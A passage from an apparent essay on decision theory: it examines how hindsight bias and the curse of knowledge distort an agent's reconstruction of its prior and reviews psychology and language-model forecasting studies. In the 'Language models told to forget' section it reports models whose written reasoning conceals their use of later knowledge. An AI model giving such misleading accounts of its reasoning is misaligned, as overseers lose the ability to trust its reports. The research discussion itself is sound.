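The agent can therefore use what it knows about genetics without having to imagine what it would have believed before it existed. People who disagree about the size of the universe may well agree about heredity. But they also needed priors to interpret the evidence about heredity, so the regress continues with those priors.

One can reply that every justification stops somewhere, so a biased origin isn't enough reason for an agent to abandon its prior. This seems reasonable for the prior as a whole, since an agent that abandoned all of it would have nothing left to reason with. The reply is weaker when it defends a single number that the agent knows was shifted by a particular cause. A late adopter can compare its strong and weak reconstructions without tracing its prior to a first origin. The regress is a bigger problem for the other part of Hanson's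 condition, which requires the two reconstructions, once they agree, to also match the pre-prior's chance of being strong. That chance is about as hard to find as s was.

Another objection is that the condition is too strict. In an exchange in *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality*, someone suspects that if they had been born in the Dark Ages, they would have assigned probabilities much less rationally. They regard that other self as mistaken, not as having correctly updated on different data. Hanson replies that anyone who thinks this way is not pre-rational as his paper defines it. The paper's aim was to show that people who aren't crazy, and who commonly believe this of one another, can't agree to disagree. His position is consistent, but it makes pre-rationality an ideal that few people could meet.

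A strong agent could make the same objection to the test, claiming that winning taught it the importance of patience and that its weak self would have been wrong to miss this. But a weak agent could say the same about the importance of a large stake. The strong agent needs a reason to prefer its own pattern that doesn't depend on having won, and its weak self could have used any such reason too.

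The test also relies on the agent, which knows that it is strong, to judge what it would have concluded if it had turned out weak.

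## Hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge

When a strong agent asks what it would have thought had it not known what it now knows, it is attempting a task that psychologists have studied in people since the 1970s. People do it badly, and their errors are mostly in the same direction.

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know that something happened to overstate how likely it was beforehand. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a voter who thought in August 2008 that Barack Obama had a 60% chance of becoming president. After the election, the same voter puts the August chance at 80% or more. The curse of knowledge is a failure to set aside what one knows when judging how things look to someone who knows less. It can occur without an outcome, as when programmers write a manual that only other programmers can follow.

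Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, treat hindsight bias as the curse of knowledge applied to one's own earlier self. A late adopter is susceptible to hindsight bias when it estimates s, and to the wider curse of knowledge when it works out what its earlier self or its counterparty understood about contests.

Suppose the agent in the transfer example had a credence of 0.6 in being strong before the contest. Giving was then worth 0.6 units, so it should hand over its unit. If it makes the voter's mistake, it reconstructs that credence, s, as 0.8. Giving now seems worth −0.2 units, so it keeps the unit. The agent may be sincere, and its reasoning about policies is correct apart from that one number. But a counterparty that foresees the mistake will give a weak agent nothing, so by the true prior the agent loses 0.6 units on average because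 of the bias.

Camerer and colleagues describe the error with a simple formula. Let I₀ be what the less informed person knows, and let I₁ be all of that plus something more. Someone who knows I₁ and wants to predict the other person's estimate of a quantity X should answer E(X | I₀), the best estimate from I₀ alone. A person under the curse answers

w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀),

where w is 0 for someone who sets the extra knowledge aside completely and 1 for someone who assumes that everybody shares it. A strong agent's best estimate from all it knows is 1, so it rebuilds s as w + (1 − w)s. With a true s of 0.6 and a w of one half, the result is 0.8. The choice flips once w exceeds 3/8. In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, w would have to exceed 0.98, so an agent could be badly biased there and still pay.

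### Historical outcomes

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, describes the experiments that started this field. In the first, 367 students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events: a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had really happened, which was false for three of the groups. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the account. The table shows one set of students' average estimates for the war.

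| Outcome | Students who read no outcome | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people gave an outcome a higher probability when it had been reported. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, with a range of 3.6 to 23.4. Reporting an outcome multiplied its odds by 1.96 on average and by 3.5 at most, with larger effects for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. If s is 0.6, the odds are 3 to 2. The average factor would raise s to about 0.746, just short of the agent's threshold, and the largest would raise it to 0.84.

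This first experiment doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because the students were free to learn something from the outcome. The second is much closer to a late adopter's task. Fischhoff gave 80 other students the accounts with an outcome attached and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. In 13 of 16 cases, they still gave the reported outcome a higher average probability than uninformed students did. The average difference was 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than the 10.8 in the first experiment, so trying to ignore the outcome had hardly helped.

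The results were uneven, though. For the war, students who were trying to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, against 29.4% from students who didn't know the result. For two of the other three outcomes, students trying to ignore the outcome rated it slightly less likely than students who didn't know the result. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except sampling error. In one of the therapy cases, students trying to ignore one outcome gave it 57.3%, against 39.4% from those who didn't know the result.

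In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not been told the outcome. Those who had read an outcome before guessing guessed too high in 14 of 16 cases, by 8.7 points on average. This is the curse of knowledge applied to an outcome, and a late adopter would make roughly the same error in guessing what its counterparty expected before the contest.

### Remembered forecasts

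In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested how well people remember their own forecasts, using President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before each visit, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and several months after the visits, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their original probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students also said which of the outcomes they believed had occurred.

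For those events, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% when they tried to recall their forecasts after two weeks, and 84% after three to six months.

The result was weaker for events that the students believed had not happened. Only 57% of students mostly remembered figures that were too low, which could be chance, and in one class about 60% erred the other way. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may hardly notice reports of things not happening. They add that these trips were known largely for the results they failed to produce, so some students may have remembered being surprised.

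Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to the typical memory of an event that had happened. In percentage points, the remembered probability was

54 + 0.37 × the original probability.

People therefore remembered a forecast of 60% as about 76%, which is enough to make the agent in the transfer example keep its unit. They remembered a forecast of 90% as 87%, so the distortion disappears near the top of the scale. The line describes medians over many people and events, so an agent can't use it to correct a particular memory.

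Other students had made no forecast and had to say what they would have predicted. The researchers could compare their answers only with the typical forecasts of the first group, but found much the same bias. Making a forecast beforehand therefore did little to reduce the bias in people who could no longer see their forecasts.

### Paying people to ignore what they know

Economists had reasons to doubt that such errors would persist outside a psychology class. People might take more care when money was at stake, learn from their mistakes, or lose influence to others who judged more accurately. Camerer and colleagues set out to test all three possibilities.

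Fifty-one business students first predicted the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from reports written at the start of that year. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added, and guessed the first group's average prediction. They earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of it. An unbiased guesser would have ignored the actual earnings. The 19 students who were paid but got no feedback were biased towards them, and so were the 13 who were also told the correct average after each guess. Two further groups, who hadn't seen the actual earnings, guessed without any consistent bias, so knowing the earnings caused the bias.

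One of the reports suggests how this could happen. It mentioned that an acquisition had cut a company's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. Someone who knew about the rise could easily suppose that any careful reader would have added the 30 cents back, but the remark stands out mainly because it explains the rise.

In the market test, two groups of nine students traded an asset that paid the earlier group's average prediction. Prices settled between that prediction and the actual earnings. The traders' own guesses after trading were about half as biased as those of people working alone, though the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Less biased traders traded slightly more, which may have passed some of their information to the others.

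If trading lowered w from 0.5 to 0.25, the agent in the transfer example would reconstruct its s of 0.6 as 0.7 and give. But a late adopter usually reconstructs its prior on its own, and a market would help only if some of the traders were less biased than the adopter.

### A precaution before and after a flood

An average shift of ten points can change a decision when there is a threshold nearby, as there is in the transfer example and in an experiment on negligence law. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) had 76 Stanford students follow a half-hour recorded hearing about a city's new drawbridge. An operator on duty through the winter would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. Hiring one was therefore worthwhile only if the yearly probability of such a flood was above 10%.

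Some students heard the case as a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard nearly identical evidence as a trial. In their version, the city had hired nobody and a flood had followed in the first winter, and they had to judge the city by what it could have known when it decided. Only 24% of the first group would have hired the operator, but 57% of the second held the city responsible for not having done so. (A judge's warning about hindsight, which half of the second group heard, made no difference.)

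Part of the gap may come from the setting, because a trial is about blame and a planning meeting is about risk. On average, students who thought the precaution worthwhile put the probability at about 16% before the flood and 18% after it, while the rest put it at about 7% both times. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the students may first have judged whether the risk was above 10% and then picked a figure to match. An agent that knows its threshold is 3/4 could arrive at its s in the same way.

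The planning group may instead have been wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski call this a "foresight bias", in which people underestimate the chance of events that have not happened yet. Fischhoff and Beyth's data give the idea some support. According to the students' own reports, events they had given no chance happened 10% of the time, and events they had put at 5% happened 16% of the time. Any shift away from the credence an agent actually had is an error if the agent wants to recover that credence, but an upward shift might sometimes bring it closer if it wants the credence it ought to have had.

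### Size and reliability

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. If estimates follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. In *The hindsight bias* (1991), Christensen-Szalanski and Willham analyzed 122 studies and put the effect at a correlation of 0.17. They call this small, but it converts to about 0.35 standard deviations, which is close to the 2004 estimate.

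The bias is larger for general-knowledge questions than for real events and case histories, and larger for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Winning a contest is a real and welcome event, so a late adopter that resembled the people in these studies might be somewhat less biased than average.

Recent replications have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. It also repeated an experiment on judgements about future events from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) with 608 people, and found an effect of 0.40. But two other attempts to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 study failed. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between judgements made with and without the outcome, and *Hindsight Bias* (Seda, Fatori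 and Batistuzzo, 2025) concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Many studies have found the bias, so these failures don't show that it is absent, but they make it unsafe to assume that it is equally strong in every group or with every kind of material.

### How the bias arises

People seldom store an old estimate in a form they can retrieve, so they usually work it out again from what they now believe. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, write that learning the outcome may impair memory of the original judgement or distort the reconstruction of a judgement the person can no longer recall. After learning that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres high, for example, people remember their own guesses as closer to 300 than they were.

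The outcome also changes how much weight people give to the rest of their evidence. One sentence in Fischhoff's account of the war said the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated it 5.8, those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.1, and those with no outcome rated it 4.3. Students trying to ignore a British victory thought they would have seen the sentence's importance anyway. A late adopter that deletes "I won" from its evidence but keeps the weights it formed after winning would make the same mistake, much like the agent that noticed the value of patience only because it was looking for an explanation of its success.

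Anchoring is another possible cause. People often estimate a number by starting from one that comes to mind and adjusting it, and they tend to stop too early. Fischhoff suggests that someone who knows the outcome may start at a probability of 1 and look for reasons to go lower. A strong agent that started there and ran out of reasons at 0.8 would never get down to 0.6. Fischhoff and Beyth think people may also anchor on their whole present state of mind and be unable to adjust far enough back to their earlier one.

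A third explanation is that understanding why something happened makes it seem inevitable. Fischhoff calls this "creeping determinism" and compares it to solving a maze backwards, which hides the possible wrong turns. Roese and Vohs report that the bias is stronger when an outcome has a simple causal explanation. A surprising outcome can also increase the bias, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. An agent that is still puzzled by its victory may therefore reconstruct its earlier prior more accurately than one that has a simple explanation for the victory.

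Hindsight bias also depends on how easily people can explain the outcome. People asked to give ten reasons for what happened showed less bias than people asked for two, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the outcome had been unpredictable. The effect disappeared when experimenters led them to attribute the difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

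Roese and Vohs separate three beliefs that hindsight can distort: "I said it would happen", "it had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". These correspond roughly to different things a late adopter might mean by s. An agent that wants its actual first credence relies on memory, one that wants the objective chance relies on its sense of how inevitable the result was, and one that wants the credence it should have had relies on its judgment of what it could have foreseen. The wish to think well of oneself mainly affects this last judgment. Roese and Vohs acknowledge that there is still little evidence that the three beliefs are distinct.

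### When the outcome is real evidence

Raising one's estimate of an event's probability after it happens is not always a bias. Fischhoff and Beyth describe someone drawing balls, with replacement, from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two reds and two blues, the probability that the next ball will be blue is 50%. If it is blue, the urn probably holds mostly blue balls, so that draw probably had a better than even chance of coming out blue. If every mix was equally likely to begin with, the new estimate of that chance is 4/7, or about 57%.

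Courts face the same question when they ask how risky someone's conduct was. The law article *Hindsight Evidence* argues that they have never systematically considered what an accident shows about its own earlier probability. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly risk of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 13%, an average of 9%. A flood is 2.6 times as probable under the higher figure, so after one happens the juror's estimate should rise to about 10.8%. In Kamin and Rachlinski's case, that increase is enough to change the verdict without any bias, although jurors were instructed to use only what the city could have known.

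Whether a shift is an error depends on what someone is estimating. The outcome is relevant to how likely the event really was, given everything one now knows, but not to what one believed beforehand or should have concluded from the evidence available then. Fischhoff's second experiment and the study of Nixon's trips asked people what they would have said or did say, so learning the outcome doesn't justify a shift in their answers.

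A late adopter can make the wrong choice even if its inference is sound. Suppose that before the contest it thought its chance of being strong was equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.95, so its s was 0.6. Being strong is 3.8 times as probable if the chance was 0.95, so when the agent learns that it is strong, its best estimate of that chance rises to about 0.8, the same figure that hindsight bias produced. But as with Meacham's averaging formula, the agent has to use the weights from before the contest. With those weights, s is still 0.6, so it should give.

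Sound inference is easier to undo than hindsight bias, because an agent that still has its likelihoods can divide them out of its posterior. Someone with hindsight bias has no such likelihoods and generally doesn't know that anything has changed.

Blank and colleagues report that some psychologists see hindsight bias as a by-product of effective learning. For most purposes an updated judgement is more useful than the one it replaced, so a mind loses little by overwriting the old one. The late adopter would also have lost little by doing so, as long as it acted on its posteriors. An agent that learns by exact conditioning loses its old prior too, but the rule doesn't make it mistake its present beliefs for its earlier ones.

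### From one estimate to a whole prior

All of these studies tested people, usually students, who gave a few numbers about events they had often only just read about. No participant had to reconstruct a whole prior or use it to choose policies. The proposed causes are features of human memory and judgement. An agent with exact records might have none of them, and language models need to be tested separately.

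If an agent does reason as people do, the error may extend beyond s. Fischhoff's figures suggest that knowing the outcome can also change the relative probabilities people assign to outcomes that didn't happen. Students who read no outcome thought a stalemate without a peace settlement was 2.6 times as likely as a stalemate with one. Students who read that the British had won thought it was only 1.1 times as likely (15.3% against 13.4%). Each group had only 20 students, so some of this difference may be noise.

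In the version of the transfer example with two ways of being weak, this kind of change can determine whether the agent gives its unit. Giving is worth 3r(1 − s) − s there, where r is the share of weak cases in which the counterparty's 3 units can reach the agent. Suppose the agent correctly reconstructs s as 0.6 but reconstructs r as 0.4 when it was really 0.8. Giving is worth 0.36, but the agent calculates −0.12 and keeps its unit.

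The formula with w also gives what a strong agent and a weak one would each reconstruct. If the true s is 0.6 and w is one half in both cases, the agent reconstructs 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Setting s equal to the weighted average of these two figures gives s = 0.8s + 0.3(1 − s), and solving for s gives exactly 0.6. This method recovers the true s for any w below 1, as long as w is the same in both cases. Fischhoff and Beyth's results suggest that w often differs, since their students were less biased about events that had not happened.

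A strong agent also has to guess the 0.3, because it has never been weak after this contest, and the curse of knowledge affects that guess too. If it assumes its weak self would have arrived at 0.65, the same equation gives an s of about 0.76, and the agent keeps its unit.

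## Records and judges that never had the information

A strong agent that reconstructs s from its own judgement has to undo the influence of knowing the outcome. It could instead look for a source without that knowledge, such as a forecast made before the contest or a person who hasn't heard who won. Both are usually better than trying to ignore the result, though neither gives a late adopter everything it needs.

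### Trying to disregard the outcome

The easiest method is to tell people to answer as if they didn't know. This had little effect with Fischhoff's historical accounts or with plain facts. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, Fischhoff gave 120 volunteers questions such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. One group saw 25 questions with the right answers marked and tried to respond as though the answers weren't marked. On 19 of the questions, the group gave the right answer a higher average probability than people who had answered unaided.

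Another group answered the questions, saw the right answers immediately afterwards, and then tried to recall their responses. The average probability they gave to the right answer rose only from 61.9% to 64.5%, which could be chance. A memory less than an hour old is therefore a fairly good record, unlike the months-old memories of forecasts about Nixon's trips. Even so, when they misremembered which answer they had chosen, 52 of their 79 errors were in their own favour. Among people who never saw the answers, such errors split about evenly.

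Fischhoff also tried urging people to think harder and warning them about the bias, but neither had an appreciable effect. Instructions had some effect in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022). Participants judged the same outcomes several times, and their probabilities fell when an instruction to judge from foresight followed one to judge from hindsight. People can evidently adjust in the right direction when asked, but they may not fully recover the probabilities they would have given before learning the outcome.

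A more demanding method is to think of reasons things might have gone differently. Slovic and Fischhoff reduced hindsight bias about scientific results by making people consider how the research could have turned out otherwise. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker cite that work and a 1988 study by Hal Arkes and others as evidence that the method weakens the bias without removing it, but they also found a way to make the method backfire.

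In their second experiment, 79 students read about the war between the British and the Gurkhas. Most also read who had won, and some of these listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. They then estimated the probability they would have given the winner if they hadn't known the outcome. The last column of the table applies the same change in odds to a late adopter whose s was really 0.6.

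| What the students did | Average probability of the winner | Reconstructed s |
|---|---|---|
| Read no outcome | 48.3% | 0.60 |
| Read the outcome, listed nothing | 58.2% | 0.69 |
| Read the outcome, listed two ways | 54.3% | 0.66 |
| Read the outcome, listed ten ways | 68.0% | 0.77 |

Only the agent that tried hardest would wrongly keep its unit. Students found it hard to think of ten ways, and that difficulty apparently made the other side's chances look poor. Listing two ways was easy, but the result didn't differ significantly from either of the first two rows, so the study doesn't show that listing two helped.

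Even when considering alternatives helps, people may not have recovered their earlier view. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two other explanations for the improvement. People may split the difference between the outcome and its opposite, or they may become less certain and settle on a middling answer. Either habit would correct an agent that had drifted up from 0.6 to 0.8, but it would mislead an agent whose s really was 0.9, because moving down to 0.7 would make it give up a unit it should keep.

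Fischhoff advised people to ask, when they hear a fact, whether they would have believed the opposite. This is close to asking what a weak agent would have concluded, and Fischhoff had no evidence that the advice worked.

### Forecasts recorded in advance

*For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, an essay on historical judgement, says that even arguing against the outcome is not enough and recommends going back to original records. For example, someone judging how surprising the attack on Pearl Harbor was would look for transcripts of what the commanders there had heard before seven that morning. An investor could look for a notebook listing the stocks they had considered before choosing one.

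A person's sense of how predictable an outcome was cannot replace a record of what they expected. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated an outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning it than they had beforehand. Yet when they recalled their earlier expectations, their answers had shifted towards the outcome by an average of 7.2 points. A late adopter could likewise be convinced that its victory was not inevitable and still remember its forecast as higher than it was.

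Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they have the data, so they can't later present an unexpected result as the one they were looking for. Economists have built a platform where other researchers, policymakers and practitioners predict a study's results. A prediction takes 5 to 15 minutes, and the team running the study receives the predictions only after gathering its data.

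A late adopter that logged a credence of 0.6 before the contest can look it up, so it doesn't have to undo an update or estimate a bias. The log is the best source for the credence it actually had on that date.

A log covers only the questions someone thought to ask. Suppose the counterparty can get its 3 units to a weak agent only if a certain road is open. The agent logged a 0.6 chance of being strong and a 0.7 chance of the road being open, but it never considered the two together. The probability of being weak with the road open could have been anything from 0.1 to 0.4. Giving is worth three times that probability, minus 0.6, so its value could be anywhere from −0.3 to +0.6, and the two entries don't determine whether to give even if both are accurate.

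A log would need 1,023 numbers to cover every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Few people would keep one, and an agent that recorded forecasts only to predict what would happen, with no plans to become updateless, would be especially unlikely to. A diary is easier to keep but often too vague. "I'll probably win" could mean a probability of 0.7, in which case the agent should give, or 0.8, in which case it should keep.

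An agent also can't tell from a log which evidence to set aside. If it recorded its forecast after years of training, the forecast already reflects that training. To work out what it should have believed with no evidence, the agent would have to correct the forecast for the training, and the log doesn't contain the information needed to do that.

### Language models told to forget

Language models offer a way to compare pretended ignorance with the real thing. A model learns from text up to some cutoff date, so it knows how many past events turned out. This is a nuisance for researchers who want to measure how well models forecast, because waiting for new events takes months or years. One shortcut is to ask about past events and tell the model to use only what was known before a certain date. (The biographer Douglas Freeman tried something similar, resolving not to know about later events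 while writing about each period of Robert E. Lee's life. As the essay on historical judgement dryly points out, this assumes one might not know who surrendered at Appomattox.)

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether the shortcut works. They gave nine models yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest model cutoff, and about 275 resolved after the latest. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, when none of the questions had resolved. They graded each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

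If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap. The remaining gap ranged from 0.010 for business questions to 0.111 for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage that models learn the results thoroughly.

Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, which suggests the two sets were similarly difficult. The researchers counted only predictions from each question's first two weeks, to keep hindsight out of the human scores too. They also compared two models on questions that resolved in late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions that neither could have known about.

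Errors of this size can matter to a late adopter. If the true s is 0.6, an honest forecast of a contest the agent then won would score 0.16. If leaked knowledge improved that score by the gap for business questions, the agent would reconstruct s as about 0.61 and give, but if the improvement matched the gap for politics questions, it would reconstruct s as about 0.78 and keep its unit. These gaps are averages over many questions, so they show only the rough size of the problem.

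The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to whether they had used information from after their supposed cutoff. When the researchers asked for reasoning, nearly all of it didn't mention later events. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10 to 20% as a rough starting point for the chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024, but its final answer was 4%, and there was no ceasefire. Other lapses were obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratifications that came after the cutoff.

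Models trained specifically to reason had slightly cleaner reasoning but larger gaps, 0.097 against 0.067 for other models. Li and colleagues suggest that such training rewards both correct answers and reasoning that appears to follow instructions, so a model learns to justify an answer it already has. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

The newest model tested was GPT-5.1, so the study's figures don't cover the models in use at the end of 2026. Better models may have learned to set knowledge aside, but we shouldn't expect this just because they reason better. The study tested only prompts, so it doesn't show whether removing knowledge from a model's parameters would work better.

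Researchers can also mask identifying details in the question. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) reports that models predicting stock returns can benefit from later knowledge even when prompts forbid it. Masking reduces the problem but may damage the meaning of the text. If a late adopter hid every detail that identified its own contest, it might be left with a question about contests in general.

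### Models trained only on earlier text

The alternative is a model that never saw the later text. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models, each only on text available at a given point in time, and used them to predict the next day's stock returns from financial news. Measured by return relative to risk, the predictions did about as well as those of leading models with no such limit, so they concluded that look-ahead bias, the advantage from having seen later information, was modest.

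*DatedGPT* (2026) found a clearer effect. It tested twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters each, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, on about 61,000 sets of news headlines, each about one company on one day. Models whose training data covered the period being predicted had an extra return of 26.4 basis points (about a quarter of a percentage point) per standard deviation.

These findings are compatible. He and colleagues note that the size of the bias depends on the model and the task, and that a prediction method built on top of a language model can make up for the model's weaker grasp of language. How one company's shares moved on one day is also probably harder to memorize than who won an election. A "modest" bias in stock prediction therefore doesn't show that the bias would be modest for a widely discussed contest.

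For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a copy of itself saved before the contest. Unlike a log, the copy could estimate how likely the agent was to be weak with the road open, even if nobody had thought of the road at the time. The agent could also describe the counterparty's whole offer and ask which policy the copy would choose. Because the copy doesn't know the result, it can rank the policies by its present beliefs without being updateless.

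The main drawback is that an earlier version may reason worse. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes instruction-following models, including one trained only on text up to 1999, and acknowledges that the date limits reduce their performance. Training only on earlier text keeps a model from learning about later events, but having less text to learn from may also make it worse at drawing conclusions from earlier ones.

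Suppose a saved copy puts s at 0.5 because it fails to see how much its training should help, while the present agent, trying to ignore the result, gets 0.8. The difference may come partly from hindsight and partly from better reasoning, and comparing the two figures doesn't show how much comes from each. If the agent wants the credence it actually had, it should use the copy's 0.5, including the mistake. To find the credence it ought to have had, it needs to correct the mistake without using the result. *Open-minded updatelessness* recommends combining present understanding with earlier evidence, but a saved copy provides only earlier understanding.

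The copy may also interpret the question differently. *NoLBERT* (2025) points out that "running a program" meant organizing an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century. Its model learned only from text written between 1976 and 1995, partly to avoid mixing the language of different periods. An agent that has since developed new concepts for thinking about contests may have to explain them to its copy, and the explanation could reveal what it learned by winning.

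A date on a file also doesn't prove what information a copy had. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's training information can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, because developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the model has no later information. The release date is a safer limit, provided nobody has since added information to the model's standing instructions. *DatedGPT* checks its models by measuring how well they predict text from different periods. A late adopter could similarly test its copy on other events from around the time of the contest.

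### Advisers who were never told

Humans, and any other agents without a saved copy, can ask someone who hasn't heard the result. Many experiments on hindsight bias use such people as a comparison group. These advisers can answer new questions, and they may reason as well as the agent or better.

But judges who never had the information can learn something from being asked. In the transfer example, only a strong agent has a unit to hand over, so a weak one has less reason to ask whether it should. Suppose a strong agent always asks for advice and a weak one asks 40% of the time. An adviser who knows these rates and initially puts the probability that the agent is strong at 0.6 should raise it to about 0.79 when the agent asks. An agent that used this figure as its s would keep its unit, mistaking its own information for an independent opinion.

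It could avoid this by making sure the adviser hears the same question whatever the result. To do that, it has to ask before the contest or have someone else who doesn't know the result ask. A prediction platform does this by asking about each study before the data are in.

The background the agent provides can also reveal the result, even if the adviser is never told who won. After winning, the agent may describe how patiently it plays and leave out how small its stake was, because knowing the result makes patience seem more relevant. Sending the complete records from before the contest would help, if they exist and the adviser has time to read them.

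Even an innocent question can influence the answer by listing some possibilities and not others. Fischhoff gave uninformed students four possible endings to the Gurkha war, two of them stalemates, and they put neither side's chance of winning much above one in three. Sanna and colleagues asked their uninformed students only how likely one side was to win, and the average answer was 48.3%. The studies used different students and were almost three decades apart, so wording may not explain the whole difference, but a question that mentions only victory makes it easy to forget that a war can end in stalemate.

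An adviser also answers from their own prior. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's training might say 0.5, while a coach who has followed it for years might say 0.9. The result has affected neither answer. Averaging a hundred such opinions would give the typical view of the people the agent asked. That may be a sensible s for an agent that wants a reasonable outside forecast, but it would match the agent's own earlier credence only by luck.

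### Learning someone else's prior

An AI could face this problem on other people's behalf. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* discusses an updateless AI that is meant to act on the human prior, which nobody can write down for it. Demski's critic proposes that the AI study humans, estimate their prior, and base its decisions on the estimate.

The AI would then have to learn about one thing while remaining updateless about another. Suppose it represents its designers in the transfer example, and their prior put s at either 0.5 or 0.95. If the AI gives the two equal weight and never finds out which is right, its average s is 0.725, so it gives. Giving is worth a full unit if the figure was 0.5, but loses 0.8 of a unit if it was 0.95. If the AI first finds out which figure was right, it can give in the first case and keep in the second, for an average of half a unit instead of a tenth.

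Learning which prior the designers had is different from learning who won. An AI that learns the result rules out the weak position, which an updateless agent still wants to count, whereas an AI that learns the designers' figure was 0.5 keeps both positions and learns how much weight to give each. Refusing to learn the figure wouldn't make the AI more faithful to its designers' prior, because the half-and-half mixture was never their prior.

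In a case this simple, an updateless AI would investigate anyway, because that is the better policy under its own mixture. But under some mixtures, ignoring the answer is the better policy, as Demski's example of rainbows and puppies showed, so Demski wants the AI to update on this question outright.

The two kinds of learning can still interfere with each other. If the AI knows that its designers' forecasts were usually accurate, their side's victory is some evidence that they had expected to win. Earlier, this inference led an agent undecided between 0.5 and 0.9 to switch from giving to keeping. A good record nearly eliminates the problem. Suppose the AI finds a log entry of 0.5, and such an entry is 99 times as likely if the designers' figure was 0.5 as if it was 0.9. Its credence in 0.5 rises from a half to 0.99. Taking the victory into account lowers that only to about 0.98, so the AI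 should still give.

Without a record, the AI might have to ask the designers, who by now know the result and are likely to remember having been more confident than they were. It might instead try to simulate what they would have said beforehand, but Li and colleagues found that models asked to disregard later events kept about half of the advantage they got from knowing about them.

Even with a perfect log, the AI can't tell which beliefs its designers endorse. Suppose they wrote down 0.9 because of a mistake that everyone in their field shared. The AI can recover the 0.9 exactly and keep the unit, and the designers may still say this isn't the prior they meant.

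## How an agent could choose the prior in its own favour

Even with good records and honest advisers, a late adopter may have several defensible values of s to choose from. A strong agent in the transfer example knows that any value above 3/4 lets it keep its unit, so when it chooses a prior it is also choosing whether to keep the unit. A theorem from statistics shows how far an agent can control its act by choosing its prior.

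### The complete class theorem

An agent chooses from a finite list of policies, and each policy has a value in each of a finite list of worlds. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. A policy is admissible if nothing dominates it. *Statistical Decision Theory* (Rougier, 2015) states Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the finite case: a policy is admissible if and only if it has the highest expected value under some prior that gives every world a positive probability.

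One direction is easy to prove. A policy that dominated the best one would have a higher average under any such prior, which is impossible because the best policy has the highest average.

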